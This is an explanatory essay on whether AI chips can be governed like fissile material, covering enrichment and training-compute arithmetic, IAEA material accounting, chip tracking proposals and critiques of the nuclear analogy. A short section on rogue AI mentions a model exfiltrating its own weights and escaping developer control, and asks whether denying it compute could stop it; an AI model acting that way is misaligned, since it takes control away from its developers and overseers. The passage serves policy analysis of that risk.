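# Compute as the fissile material of AI, and where the nonproliferation analogy breaks

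## What fissile material and compute are, and how each is measured

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised processors called AI chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centers. The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of these chips, so researchers and officials have proposed governing AI partly by finding the chips, counting them and deciding who may have them. The proposal has a precedent in nuclear policy. Since the middle of the twentieth century, governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons chiefly by controlling the materials that a bomb cannot do without, highly enriched uranium and plutonium. People who write about AI policy often compare AI chips with those materials, but whether the comparison holds depends on physical and technical facts about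 both.

### Why a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A neutron strikes a nucleus, which splits and releases two or three more neutrons, and these split further nuclei. This chain reaction runs at a steady rate in a reactor, but in a bomb it has to multiply through many generations in about a millionth of a second, before the heat drives the material apart.

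Few materials can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (2022), uses "fissile" only for isotopes that neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split. Isotopes are forms of one element that differ in their number of neutrons. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are fissile. Uranium-238 is not, because only fast neutrons can split it, and it cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, so nobody can make a bomb directly from it.

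Turning mined uranium into bomb material consists mostly of raising the share of uranium-235 from its natural 0.7%. A mill concentrates the ore into an oxide powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when gently heated. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium below 20% is called low-enriched, and most power reactors use fuel of 3% to 5%. Uranium at 20% or above is called highly enriched, and weapon designers prefer about 90%.

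Enrichment is difficult because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ only slightly in weight. A molecule of the gas containing uranium-238 is less than 1% heavier than one containing uranium-235. A centrifuge uses this difference by spinning the gas at very high speed in a tall, narrow cylinder. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall, and pipes draw off the slightly enriched gas nearer the axis. One machine enriches the gas only a little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades, with each stage feeding the next.

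Engineers count the effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium and turns out P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 shares of f, p and w. The work is then

S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x)).

A batch containing 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment has about 27.8 kg of uranium. If the plant's waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, producing the batch takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium and about 5,400 SWU of enrichment work. The plant has done about two-thirds of that work by the time the uranium reaches 4%, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, and about nine-tenths by 20%. A state with a stock of reactor fuel and a working centrifuge plant is therefore much closer to a bomb than one would guess from the enrichment percentages.

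Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but reactors produce it when a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant can then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, the plant can separate them chemically, without centrifuges, but the fuel is intensely radioactive and the work needs heavy shielding.

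### How much material is enough

The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It allows for material lost in processing, unlike the critical mass, which is the least amount that sustains a chain reaction in a given shape and setting. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

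| Material | Significant quantity | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxide |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These weights count only the uranium-235 in the material. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of it, as does 125 kg enriched to 20%. To compare different stocks, inspectors also use the "effective kilogram", which for uranium enriched to 1% or more is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A hundred kilograms at 4% is 0.16 effective kilograms, and a hundred kilograms at 90% is 81.

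The IAEA's significant quantity rests on physics, but its exact value is also a compromise over cost. Many writers mistake it for a physical minimum. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. He estimates that if the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is already short of money, so any change becomes a political dispute among its member states. Even so, nuclear controls are strong because nobody has found a way to make a nuclear weapon without fissile material.

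Most of those controls come from three institutions. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 agree not to transfer nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear energy and applies safeguards, such as material accounting and inspections, to check that states do not divert material from peaceful use. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body of exporting governments formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, agrees on common guidelines for what its members may sell and on what conditions. Its lists cover nuclear material and equipment, and dual-use goods that other industries also use.

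### Chips, clusters, training and inference

AI chips are processors built to do many simple calculations in parallel. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally developed for video graphics. Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU, is the usual unit of comparison. Analysts convert a mixed stock of chips into "H100-equivalents" by computing speed, much as inspectors convert mixed uranium into effective kilograms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "cluster" for any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system. In practice this usually means thousands of chips on a fast network inside one data center, a building that supplies them with power and cooling.

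Most current AI systems are neural networks, long sequences of arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, chips run a piece of data through the network, measure the error in its prediction, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this over trillions of words or other items. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. During inference, when the model is run, chips pass new input through the network without changing the weights.

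Training a model takes far more compute than answering a single user. But a popular model answers so many users that most AI compute goes to inference, according to Sastry and colleagues. They cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

Developers buy so many chips because AI performance has risen fairly predictably with training compute. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that training compute for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. They also explain that chips attract regulators because officials can detect, withhold and quantify them, and because few companies can make them.

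### Counting operations

Compute has two measures, and it is easy to mix them up. One is capacity: how many chips someone holds and how fast they run, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The other is the total number of operations performed (FLOP), which is how people state the size of a training run. Capacity resembles the flow rate of a pump, and total operations the volume of water that it has moved. To get from one to the other takes a simple product:

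total operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

Peak speed is the figure on the chip's data sheet, and utilization is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. Utilization stays well below 100% because chips wait for data to move through memory and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, an H100 peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training, typical utilization for language models is 20% to 60%, and training a leading model usually takes two to four months.

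Take 1,000 such chips at 30% utilization for one year, or about 31.5 million seconds:

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 31,500,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is just under the threshold in Article 51(2) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which counts a general-purpose model as having "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The 1,000 chips would cross the threshold after about 386 days, and some 4,300 chips would cross it in 90. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s. Erben and colleagues put the total at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take those chips about 94 days at 30% utilization, within their range of two to four months.

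The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also offer a method that doesn't require knowing the hardware. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens), where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the number of operations per weight and token, with two for the forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, and four for the backward pass, which computes the corrections. One example is a model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The 1,000-chip cluster would do that much computation in three days.

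Neither method is as precise as weighing. The year-long example comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilization, below the legal threshold, and 1.9 × 10^25 at 60%, above it. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. The count also depends on number format, because chips do roughly twice as many operations per second in 8-bit numbers as in 16-bit, and the guidelines count every operation equally.

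Measuring compute, unlike weighing plutonium, also requires deciding which operations count toward the model. The European Commission includes the compute a provider uses to generate private training data, even samples it later discards, but excludes safety tests and failed experiments that only taught the staff something.

The compute total is even less precise as a measure of ability. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of fissile material at which a bomb becomes possible, but 10^25 FLOP marks no comparable point, since better training methods keep getting more ability from the same number of operations. Erben and colleagues consider training compute the best available sign of a model's abilities before release, but an imperfect one. They would use a threshold to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day rather than tie it to a fixed level of ability.

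### Rogue AI and the question of starving it

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and outside human control. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer is not rogue if its developer can still switch it off, and neither is a stolen model that criminals control.

People disagree about how seriously to take this prospect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) distinguishes between people who think AI is overhyped, people who regard it as a powerful but ordinary technology, and people who see today's systems as possible precursors of ones that escape human control. Regulators have nonetheless begun to make rules for an early step toward such an escape. The European Commission includes "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model's weights leave the developer's computers, possibly through the model's own actions, among the serious incidents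 that providers of the largest models must report.

If an AI system escaped, could governments and companies deny it compute, as they try to deny fissile material to a would-be bomb-maker? A group without fissile material has no bomb, however good its design, but an escaped system has already been trained. It still needs enough chips to run inference for as long as it acts, because its weights do nothing while they sit on a disk. A training total on the scale of 10^25 FLOP would matter only if the system set out to train a successor.

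## How chips came to be compared with uranium, and what corresponds to what

People compared AI with nuclear technology for years before chips became a focus of the comparison. Bill Gates did so in 2019, calling both promising and dangerous, and early studies often looked at how governments and scientists had tried to control the atomic bomb in the 1940s. In May 2023, three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future AI systems far beyond human ability. The proposal describes an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers release a model. It would cover only projects above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. The founders thought that tracking compute and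 energy use might make such an agency workable.

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) appeared the next month and argued that the two technologies were too different for AI to borrow nuclear institutions. Supporters of the idea still had to decide what inspectors would inspect, since software cannot be weighed as uranium can. In April 2023 Mauricio Baker had already drawn on the history of nuclear arms control to suggest checking physical inputs such as chips. In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues made a broader case for governing AI through chips, and set out the parallel with uranium in an appendix. Belfield, a lead author on that paper, then designed institutions around the approach. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed an international agency to check national AI rules and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled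 on the NPT. States without certified rules would not be allowed to import advanced chips.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote that governments should aim "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officers would visit to check that the chips are at their recorded locations, and obsolete chips would go through verified disposal so that nobody quietly resells them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to cooperate out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian weapons material under the Nunn–Lugar program, and they think Washington could similarly urge China to guard its chips.

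Some public versions of the analogy go further and liken chips to the weapon itself. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has compared selling Nvidia chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The technology blogger M.G. Siegler objects that a bomb does little except destroy, while AI also has good uses. Amodei's comparison also leaves out what a chip lets its holder make, which regulators need to know to design controls.

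### Why chips rather than data, algorithms or people

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why officials can control compute more easily than the other inputs to AI systems. It is detectable, because a large cluster fills a building the size of several football fields and draws tens of megawatts. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one person's calculation cannot run another's at the same time. It is quantifiable, because anyone can count chips and read their speed from a data sheet. And its supply chain is concentrated, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

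They then rate compute against the other ingredients of AI, and against the finished model.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

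The ratings are qualitative judgements, but most are easy to explain. Once someone publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. People are hard to measure because citation counts favour older researchers and vary between fields. Civil liberties also rightly limit how far a state may control them. The trained model scores high on concentration because few organizations can make one, but that does little to help control a model that has been released or leaked.

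The table ranks compute against AI's other ingredients, not against uranium. Chips could be the easiest part of AI to control and still be much harder to control than plutonium. They emit no radiation, for instance, so customs officers cannot find them with the detectors that pick up nuclear material.

The four properties also leave out necessity, on which all the nuclear controls depend. Sastry and colleagues argue separately that compute is necessary, citing scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall regularly as its developers use more compute, data and weights. They add that the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, either had a great deal of compute or had received large grants from those who did. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between training compute and scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that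 more compute makes better models, but weaker evidence that nobody can reach a given ability without a given amount of compute, which the uranium comparison requires.

### Chips as the material

Writers who compare chips to uranium do not all match up the same things, and the appendix by Sastry and colleagues contains three versions of the comparison. Its diagram places the path from ore through yellowcake to enriched uranium beside the path from raw materials through chips to a trained model, which falls below or above some level of capability. Chips therefore correspond to yellowcake, and the trained model to enriched uranium. In a footnote, they correct this because chips carry out the process rather than being the material it works on, so a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data center more like an enrichment plant.

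Each version of the analogy implies different controls. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what a thief would have to steal and what would be left after the authorities seized the controlled item.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose, roughly, that officials treat chips like fissile material by registering each one, licensing every sale and investigating a missing batch as they would missing plutonium. They note that compute shapes a model's abilities as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. Yield is an odd choice, because safeguards are built around the amount of material needed for one bomb, whatever its yield.

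Someone who steals 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% has about a litre and a half of metal, and it is everything that nuclear controls are meant to keep from them. The IAEA estimates that a state that had prepared everything else could turn it into weapon parts in seven to ten days. A chip thief who wants to train a model with 10^25 FLOP needs about 4,300 H100s for 90 days. Nvidia sells them in servers of eight that draw about 10.2 kilowatts each, so the thief would have to steal about 540 servers. The thief would also need 5.5 megawatts of power, not counting cooling, a fast network to connect the machines, and a way to stay hidden for three months.

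A small theft of chips is therefore of little use to someone who wants to train a large model. It is much more useful to someone who already has a trained model, since running one copy may take only a few dozen chips, according to Sastry and colleagues.

The comparison also weakens when police recover what a thief took. If they find stolen uranium before it goes into a weapon, the thief is left with some knowledge but no bomb, whereas if they find stolen chips after training has finished, the thief still has the model and perhaps copies elsewhere. Treating chips as the fissile material makes sense until training ends, after which the model is the thing worth controlling.

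### Chips as centrifuges

The footnote's version fits the engineering better. A centrifuge and a chip are both machines that do a fixed amount of work per second, and in both cases the time to a finished product is the work required divided by the rate:

time to one bomb's worth = SWU needed / (centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

time to train a model = FLOP needed / (chips × peak speed × utilization)

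Nuclear analysts call the time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon its breakout time. *Another Dirac* (2010), an essay on the physicist Paul Dirac's part in the theory of centrifuges, puts the best modern machines at over a hundred separative work units (SWU) a year. At a hundred each, 54 machines would need a year to supply the 5,400 SWU required for one significant quantity, and about 220 machines would need 90 days. An AI developer can likewise use more chips to finish the same computation in fewer months.

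The amount of work also depends on the starting material. A plant that begins with reactor fuel enriched to 4% has only a third of the work left, and could finish in 90 days with about 73 of those centrifuges. Similarly, AI developers often adapt a finished model with a little further training, called fine-tuning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this typically needs less than 1% of the original compute. A downloadable model is like a stock of reactor fuel in the hands of someone who owns centrifuges, in that much of the work is already done.

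If chips are like centrifuges, officials should worry about capacity, meaning how many chips sit together, how fast they are and what they are doing. They should also watch the equipment used to make chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likens limits on advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, to limits on enrichment and reprocessing technology, while calling the parallel imperfect. That comparison fits the view of chips as nuclear material. If chips are centrifuges instead, a lithography machine is more like the specialised tools and parts a state would use to build centrifuges, many of which the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

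Belfield calls the AI supply chain more concentrated than the one for fissile material, citing 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, against one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group count covers equipment rather than fissile material, so it allows a fair comparison between chipmaking and centrifuge-making but does not measure how many places hold plutonium.

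The comparison to centrifuges fails in two places, the first of which is the input. Uranium fed into a centrifuge comes out in either the enriched product or the depleted waste, so an inspector can check the amount going in against the amount coming out. A training run leaves its data unchanged, so there is no similar balance between data and model to check. Data are also easy to copy, whereas uranium feed is itself under safeguards.

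The more important failure of the analogy is that a model still needs chips after training ends, whereas a state that has produced its highly enriched uranium can scrap the centrifuges and still build a bomb. Shutting an enrichment plant after the material has left is too late, but taking chips away from someone who has stolen a model's weights may still stop them from using it, provided that no other chips are available. Nuclear controls have no close equivalent of this second chance. The continued need for chips also makes them more sensitive than centrifuges, since a few dozen can run a stolen model.

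The nuclear focus on enrichment plants may be hard to copy for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, from production through resale, because inspectors may not reliably find a secret data center. About 500 data centers in the world have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and many could house AI chips without looking unusual. So even if a data center corresponds to an enrichment plant, it may be better to track each chip, as one would track nuclear material.

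### Weights as the material

In the appendix's diagram, the trained model corresponds to enriched uranium. On this reading, the product of the expensive process needs guarding, and the controls should resemble those around a plutonium store, with few people allowed access, careful vetting and several layers of defence.

Stealing weights, unlike stealing uranium or chips, means copying a file. The owner still has the original, so nothing is missing from the inventory and the theft may go unnoticed. Recovery is also uncertain, because deleting one copy leaves any others in place. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore put weights under information security rather than the controls on chips, and compare them with weapon designs and recipes for pathogens. They aim to keep weights from terrorists and disloyal insiders, but consider it implausible to keep them from the most capable states.

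Weapon designs are not quite the right comparison for model weights either. Studies of past nuclear programs, cited by Sastry and colleagues, found that states with access to weapon designs often still couldn't build a bomb because they lacked the material and practical skill. Someone with moderate expertise can use released weights without bearing any of the cost of training. Weights spread like a blueprint, but they also contain the results of the expensive work. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing them.

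### The case against the comparison

The two critiques considered here accept that chips are physical and scarce, but doubt that this is enough for the comparison with uranium to hold. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, Lauren Kahn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations argue that AI serves every part of the economy, while the use of fission that matters most in world politics is the bomb. They also argue that no input to AI is as easy to keep from others as plutonium. The export regime for nuclear goods works like a cartel, they write, and a cartel needs to control something that outsiders cannot get without it. Smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips to China, Chinese firms may eventually match the leading chipmakers, and better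 algorithms reduce the need for the best chips. If openly available models are good enough for most business and military purposes, governments will have less reason to stockpile controlled chips.

Part of this contrast is overdrawn. The scarcity that nuclear controls rely on comes from enrichment and reprocessing, industrial skills that a determined state can learn, as it can learn chipmaking. The commentary traces it instead to finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, but nobody can make a bomb directly from uranium ore.

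The two sides disagree less about timing than their papers' titles suggest. Kahn and Horowitz accept that export controls give a government time before competitors catch up, and ask how it should use that time. Sastry and colleagues, in their list of open questions, similarly suggest that controls on compute may affect when others gain a capability but not whether they do. The two sides still disagree about whether a temporary control should be called nonproliferation, which matters mainly because the name leads people to expect something permanent.

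The commentary's remaining argument is that AI's value rises gradually with performance, at least short of some breakthrough to superintelligence, whereas a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude weapon changes its position in the world. Kahn and Horowitz take this as a reason to drop the nuclear framework, but it also makes imperfect controls more useful. If 25 kg of uranium-235 leaks out of a safeguarded stock, it may become a bomb, so nuclear controls have to catch nearly everything. If 2% of chips leak, the smugglers gain roughly 2% of the training capacity, which leaves them far from the largest models. This does not hold for running stolen models, where a small number of smuggled chips is enough.

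In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) agree that bombs and large models both need finite physical inputs that few actors have, but they think the important similarities end there. AI has no clear line between civil and military uses, and once a developer has released a model, little can stop it from spreading. Governments also hold less of the technology than they did in the nuclear case. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two.

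Klyman and Piliero think that controls on compute can limit who builds the most advanced models, but they don't expect the same controls to work once those models exist. At that point they would regulate conduct. In 2015 the United States and China pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means to do it. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar pledge on the use of AI in influence operations. They also suggest that states give advance notice of large training runs, modelled on a US–Soviet agreement about dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Such promises are easier to agree on than to verify, and a state that secretly broke one would still have its model.

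### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, examines whether a comparison with so many exceptions is worth keeping. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work that combined artificial intelligence with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", and then followed up reference lists. The review covers the 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, engaged properly with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI.

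Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology fall into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Chips come up mostly in the work on security and institutions. One example is O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a 2024 plan named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under the plan, participating states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and together withhold key inputs from states that stay out.

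Hatz mainly argues that critics judge the analogy as a template, when many of the 43 works use it for other purposes. Some borrow nuclear vocabulary. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Others use the analogy to revive proposals that would otherwise sound extravagant, such as the early postwar plans for international control of atomic energy, which serious officials once considered.

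The analogy is also useful where the nuclear precedent failed or does not carry over to AI. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of fissionable raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to entrench American dominance, and that rivals will consider an AI proposal unfair if it does the same. A chip agreement built on American export controls, such as the one Belfield proposes, is open to that objection. Interest in chips grew partly because several researchers found that the methods used to verify arms control agreements work badly on software, which changes quickly and is easy to hide. They turned to hardware as the part of AI that inspectors could check.

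Hatz's argument is persuasive about what the comparison does for researchers, but it is limited evidence that the comparison leads to good policy, partly because of how the sample was chosen. The 43 would not include a writer who examined the analogy and concluded that it offered nothing for AI, because that writer would have had no recommendation to make. Hatz also records the reviewed scholars' own caution that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can observe how it would have gone under different controls.

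## Detecting and counting chips as nuclear material is counted

Anyone who wants to count chips can learn from the IAEA, which has counted nuclear material for more than half a century. Its inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning the listed material is really there, and complete, meaning the state has left nothing out. Correctness is hard to establish at large plutonium plants. It should be easy to establish for chips, but completeness is harder than it is for a nuclear program.

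### How the IAEA balances the books

A state first declares its nuclear material and the layout and material flows of each facility that handles it. The IAEA and the state divide the facilities into zones called material balance areas, and the operator of each zone keeps a ledger of all nuclear material that goes in and out. Usually about once a year, the operator measures all the material on hand. Inspectors then check some of it themselves by weighing containers, sending small samples to a laboratory, or measuring the heat that plutonium gives off.

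The gap between ledger and measurement is what the IAEA calls material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + inputs − outputs) − closing stock.

If a plant opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 250 kg, its ledger shows 550 kg. If the operator then finds only 547 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. MUF is negative when the operator finds more than the ledger shows.

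The meaning of material unaccounted for (MUF) depends on the material's form. Inspectors can count reactor fuel assemblies one by one, so the MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Plutonium in solution or powder has no units to count, so the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF, because every measurement has some error and some material stays behind in pipes and filters.

The IAEA also lists ways of hiding a diversion. An operator can overstate shipments in its records, borrow material from another site during an inspection, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. Inspectors therefore match each facility's reported shipments against the recipients' records. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but does not keep anyone out. Some reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, and inspectors rely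 on a seal to show that the core has stayed closed until the operator reopens it.

Inspectors also look for undeclared work by wiping surfaces and sending the cloths to a laboratory. Enrichment plants shed uranium particles too small to see, and the isotopes in them show how far the operator enriched the gas. Removing every particle is very difficult.

Inspectors have to detect missing material quickly, because a well-prepared state could turn some materials into weapon parts within weeks. A yearly count would come far too late, so they visit the most sensitive material more often. They watch both for the sudden loss of a whole significant quantity and for the same amount being taken in small portions over the year.

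### The error at a large plutonium plant

If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, its yearly balance is uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still, assuming the 80 kg is one standard deviation of a normally distributed error. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years, they can raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds 1.64 standard deviations. A real diversion must be another 1.64 standard deviations above that threshold for them to catch it 95% of the time. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore about 3.3 × 80 kg, or some 260 kg. Detecting a single significant quantity with the same confidence would require a measurement error of about 0.03%.

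More frequent balances make sudden losses easier to detect. A month's throughput is about 670 kg, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg. But someone who took 8 kg evenly over the year would remove less than 0.7 kg a month, about a tenth of the monthly error.

The usual example is Japan's Rokkasho plant. According to Greenpeace's 2002 press release *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk*, the plant could produce up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and the IAEA would not be able to detect the loss of tens of kilograms. SRS Watch (2023), an American group critical of plutonium programs, cites the Japanese utilities' figure of 6.6 tonnes at full capacity. A 1% uncertainty in that amount would still be 66 kg. In December 2022 the plant was 25 years behind schedule, and its operator postponed completion again.

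An older Japanese plant, at Tokai, had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than officials had expected from the spent fuel, according to Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003). The shortfall was 3% of the plutonium extracted, or more than 25 significant quantities. An official attributed it mostly to poor measurement and miscalculation. That is plausible, since the expected amount was itself an estimate, but the balance alone could not prove it. CNIC's *Data*, a commentary by a Japanese anti-nuclear group, also points to yearly gaps below one significant quantity that could exceed it when added up over several years. At large plants, the IAEA therefore needs seals, cameras and samples as much as it needs material accounting.

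### Counting chips where inspectors have access

Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium in solution because they are separate objects, like fuel assemblies, and do not get left behind in pipes. An inspector who can enter the building and check the chips against a list should find no material unaccounted for (MUF), apart from clerical errors and chips that technicians have replaced.

A simple item count can reveal a large discrepancy. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes press reports on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, but Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites listed only about 86,000. In the IAEA's terms, the material unaccounted for (MUF) was about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the inputs. Nobody has proved in court where the chips went, and Epoch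 AI says it is possible that none were diverted. A gap of that size at a nuclear reactor would bring inspectors at once, but no international body keeps a ledger of chips or has a duty to balance one. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international chip registry that could serve as such a ledger.

The tricks on the IAEA's list would also work with chips. An operator could fill racks with broken or older chips, or truck servers from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors. Serial numbers, surprise visits, and chips that can prove their location would make this harder.

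*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware controls should aim for the standard of an IAEA seal, which reveals tampering without having to prevent it. Seals on server racks could meet that standard, but they would prove less than seals on plutonium, because a chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its rack, while plutonium that stays in its sealed container is not in a bomb.

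Inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been doing. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power draw for billing, and inspectors could use these records today. But each provider's records cover only its own cloud, and none cover the data centers that companies run for themselves. The company using the chips often doesn't own them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

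Existing rules rely on developers' own figures for training compute, and no government has an independent way to check them. A chip count at least sets an upper limit on those figures. A thousand H100s running at full speed for a year can do at most 3.2 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers, so a developer with no other chips cannot have used 10^26 FLOP to train a model in that time.

### Looking for chips that nobody has declared

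After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment program alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA learned from this that it needed to check whether a state's declarations were complete. In 1993 the agency began a reform program that led to the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to look for undeclared work.

Chips would give nuclear inspectors much less to find. They emit no radiation, and a hall that held 10,000 of them is an ordinary empty hall once they are removed. Servers can also be shipped like any other electronics. Investigators have to rely on evidence from buildings, electricity and money.

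Satellite images show a large data center's buildings and cooling equipment, but not the chips in its racks. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) combines satellite data with Amazon's statements to estimate the number of chips at two sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. The estimate is about 750,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in June 2025 and 1.3 million by January 2026. The method works well partly because Amazon announced that a million chips would be online at the larger site, which a government hiding a data center would not do.

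Analysts can also estimate computing capacity from power use. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, from which Epoch AI infers a capacity of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the exact mix of chips, since newer ones do more work per watt.

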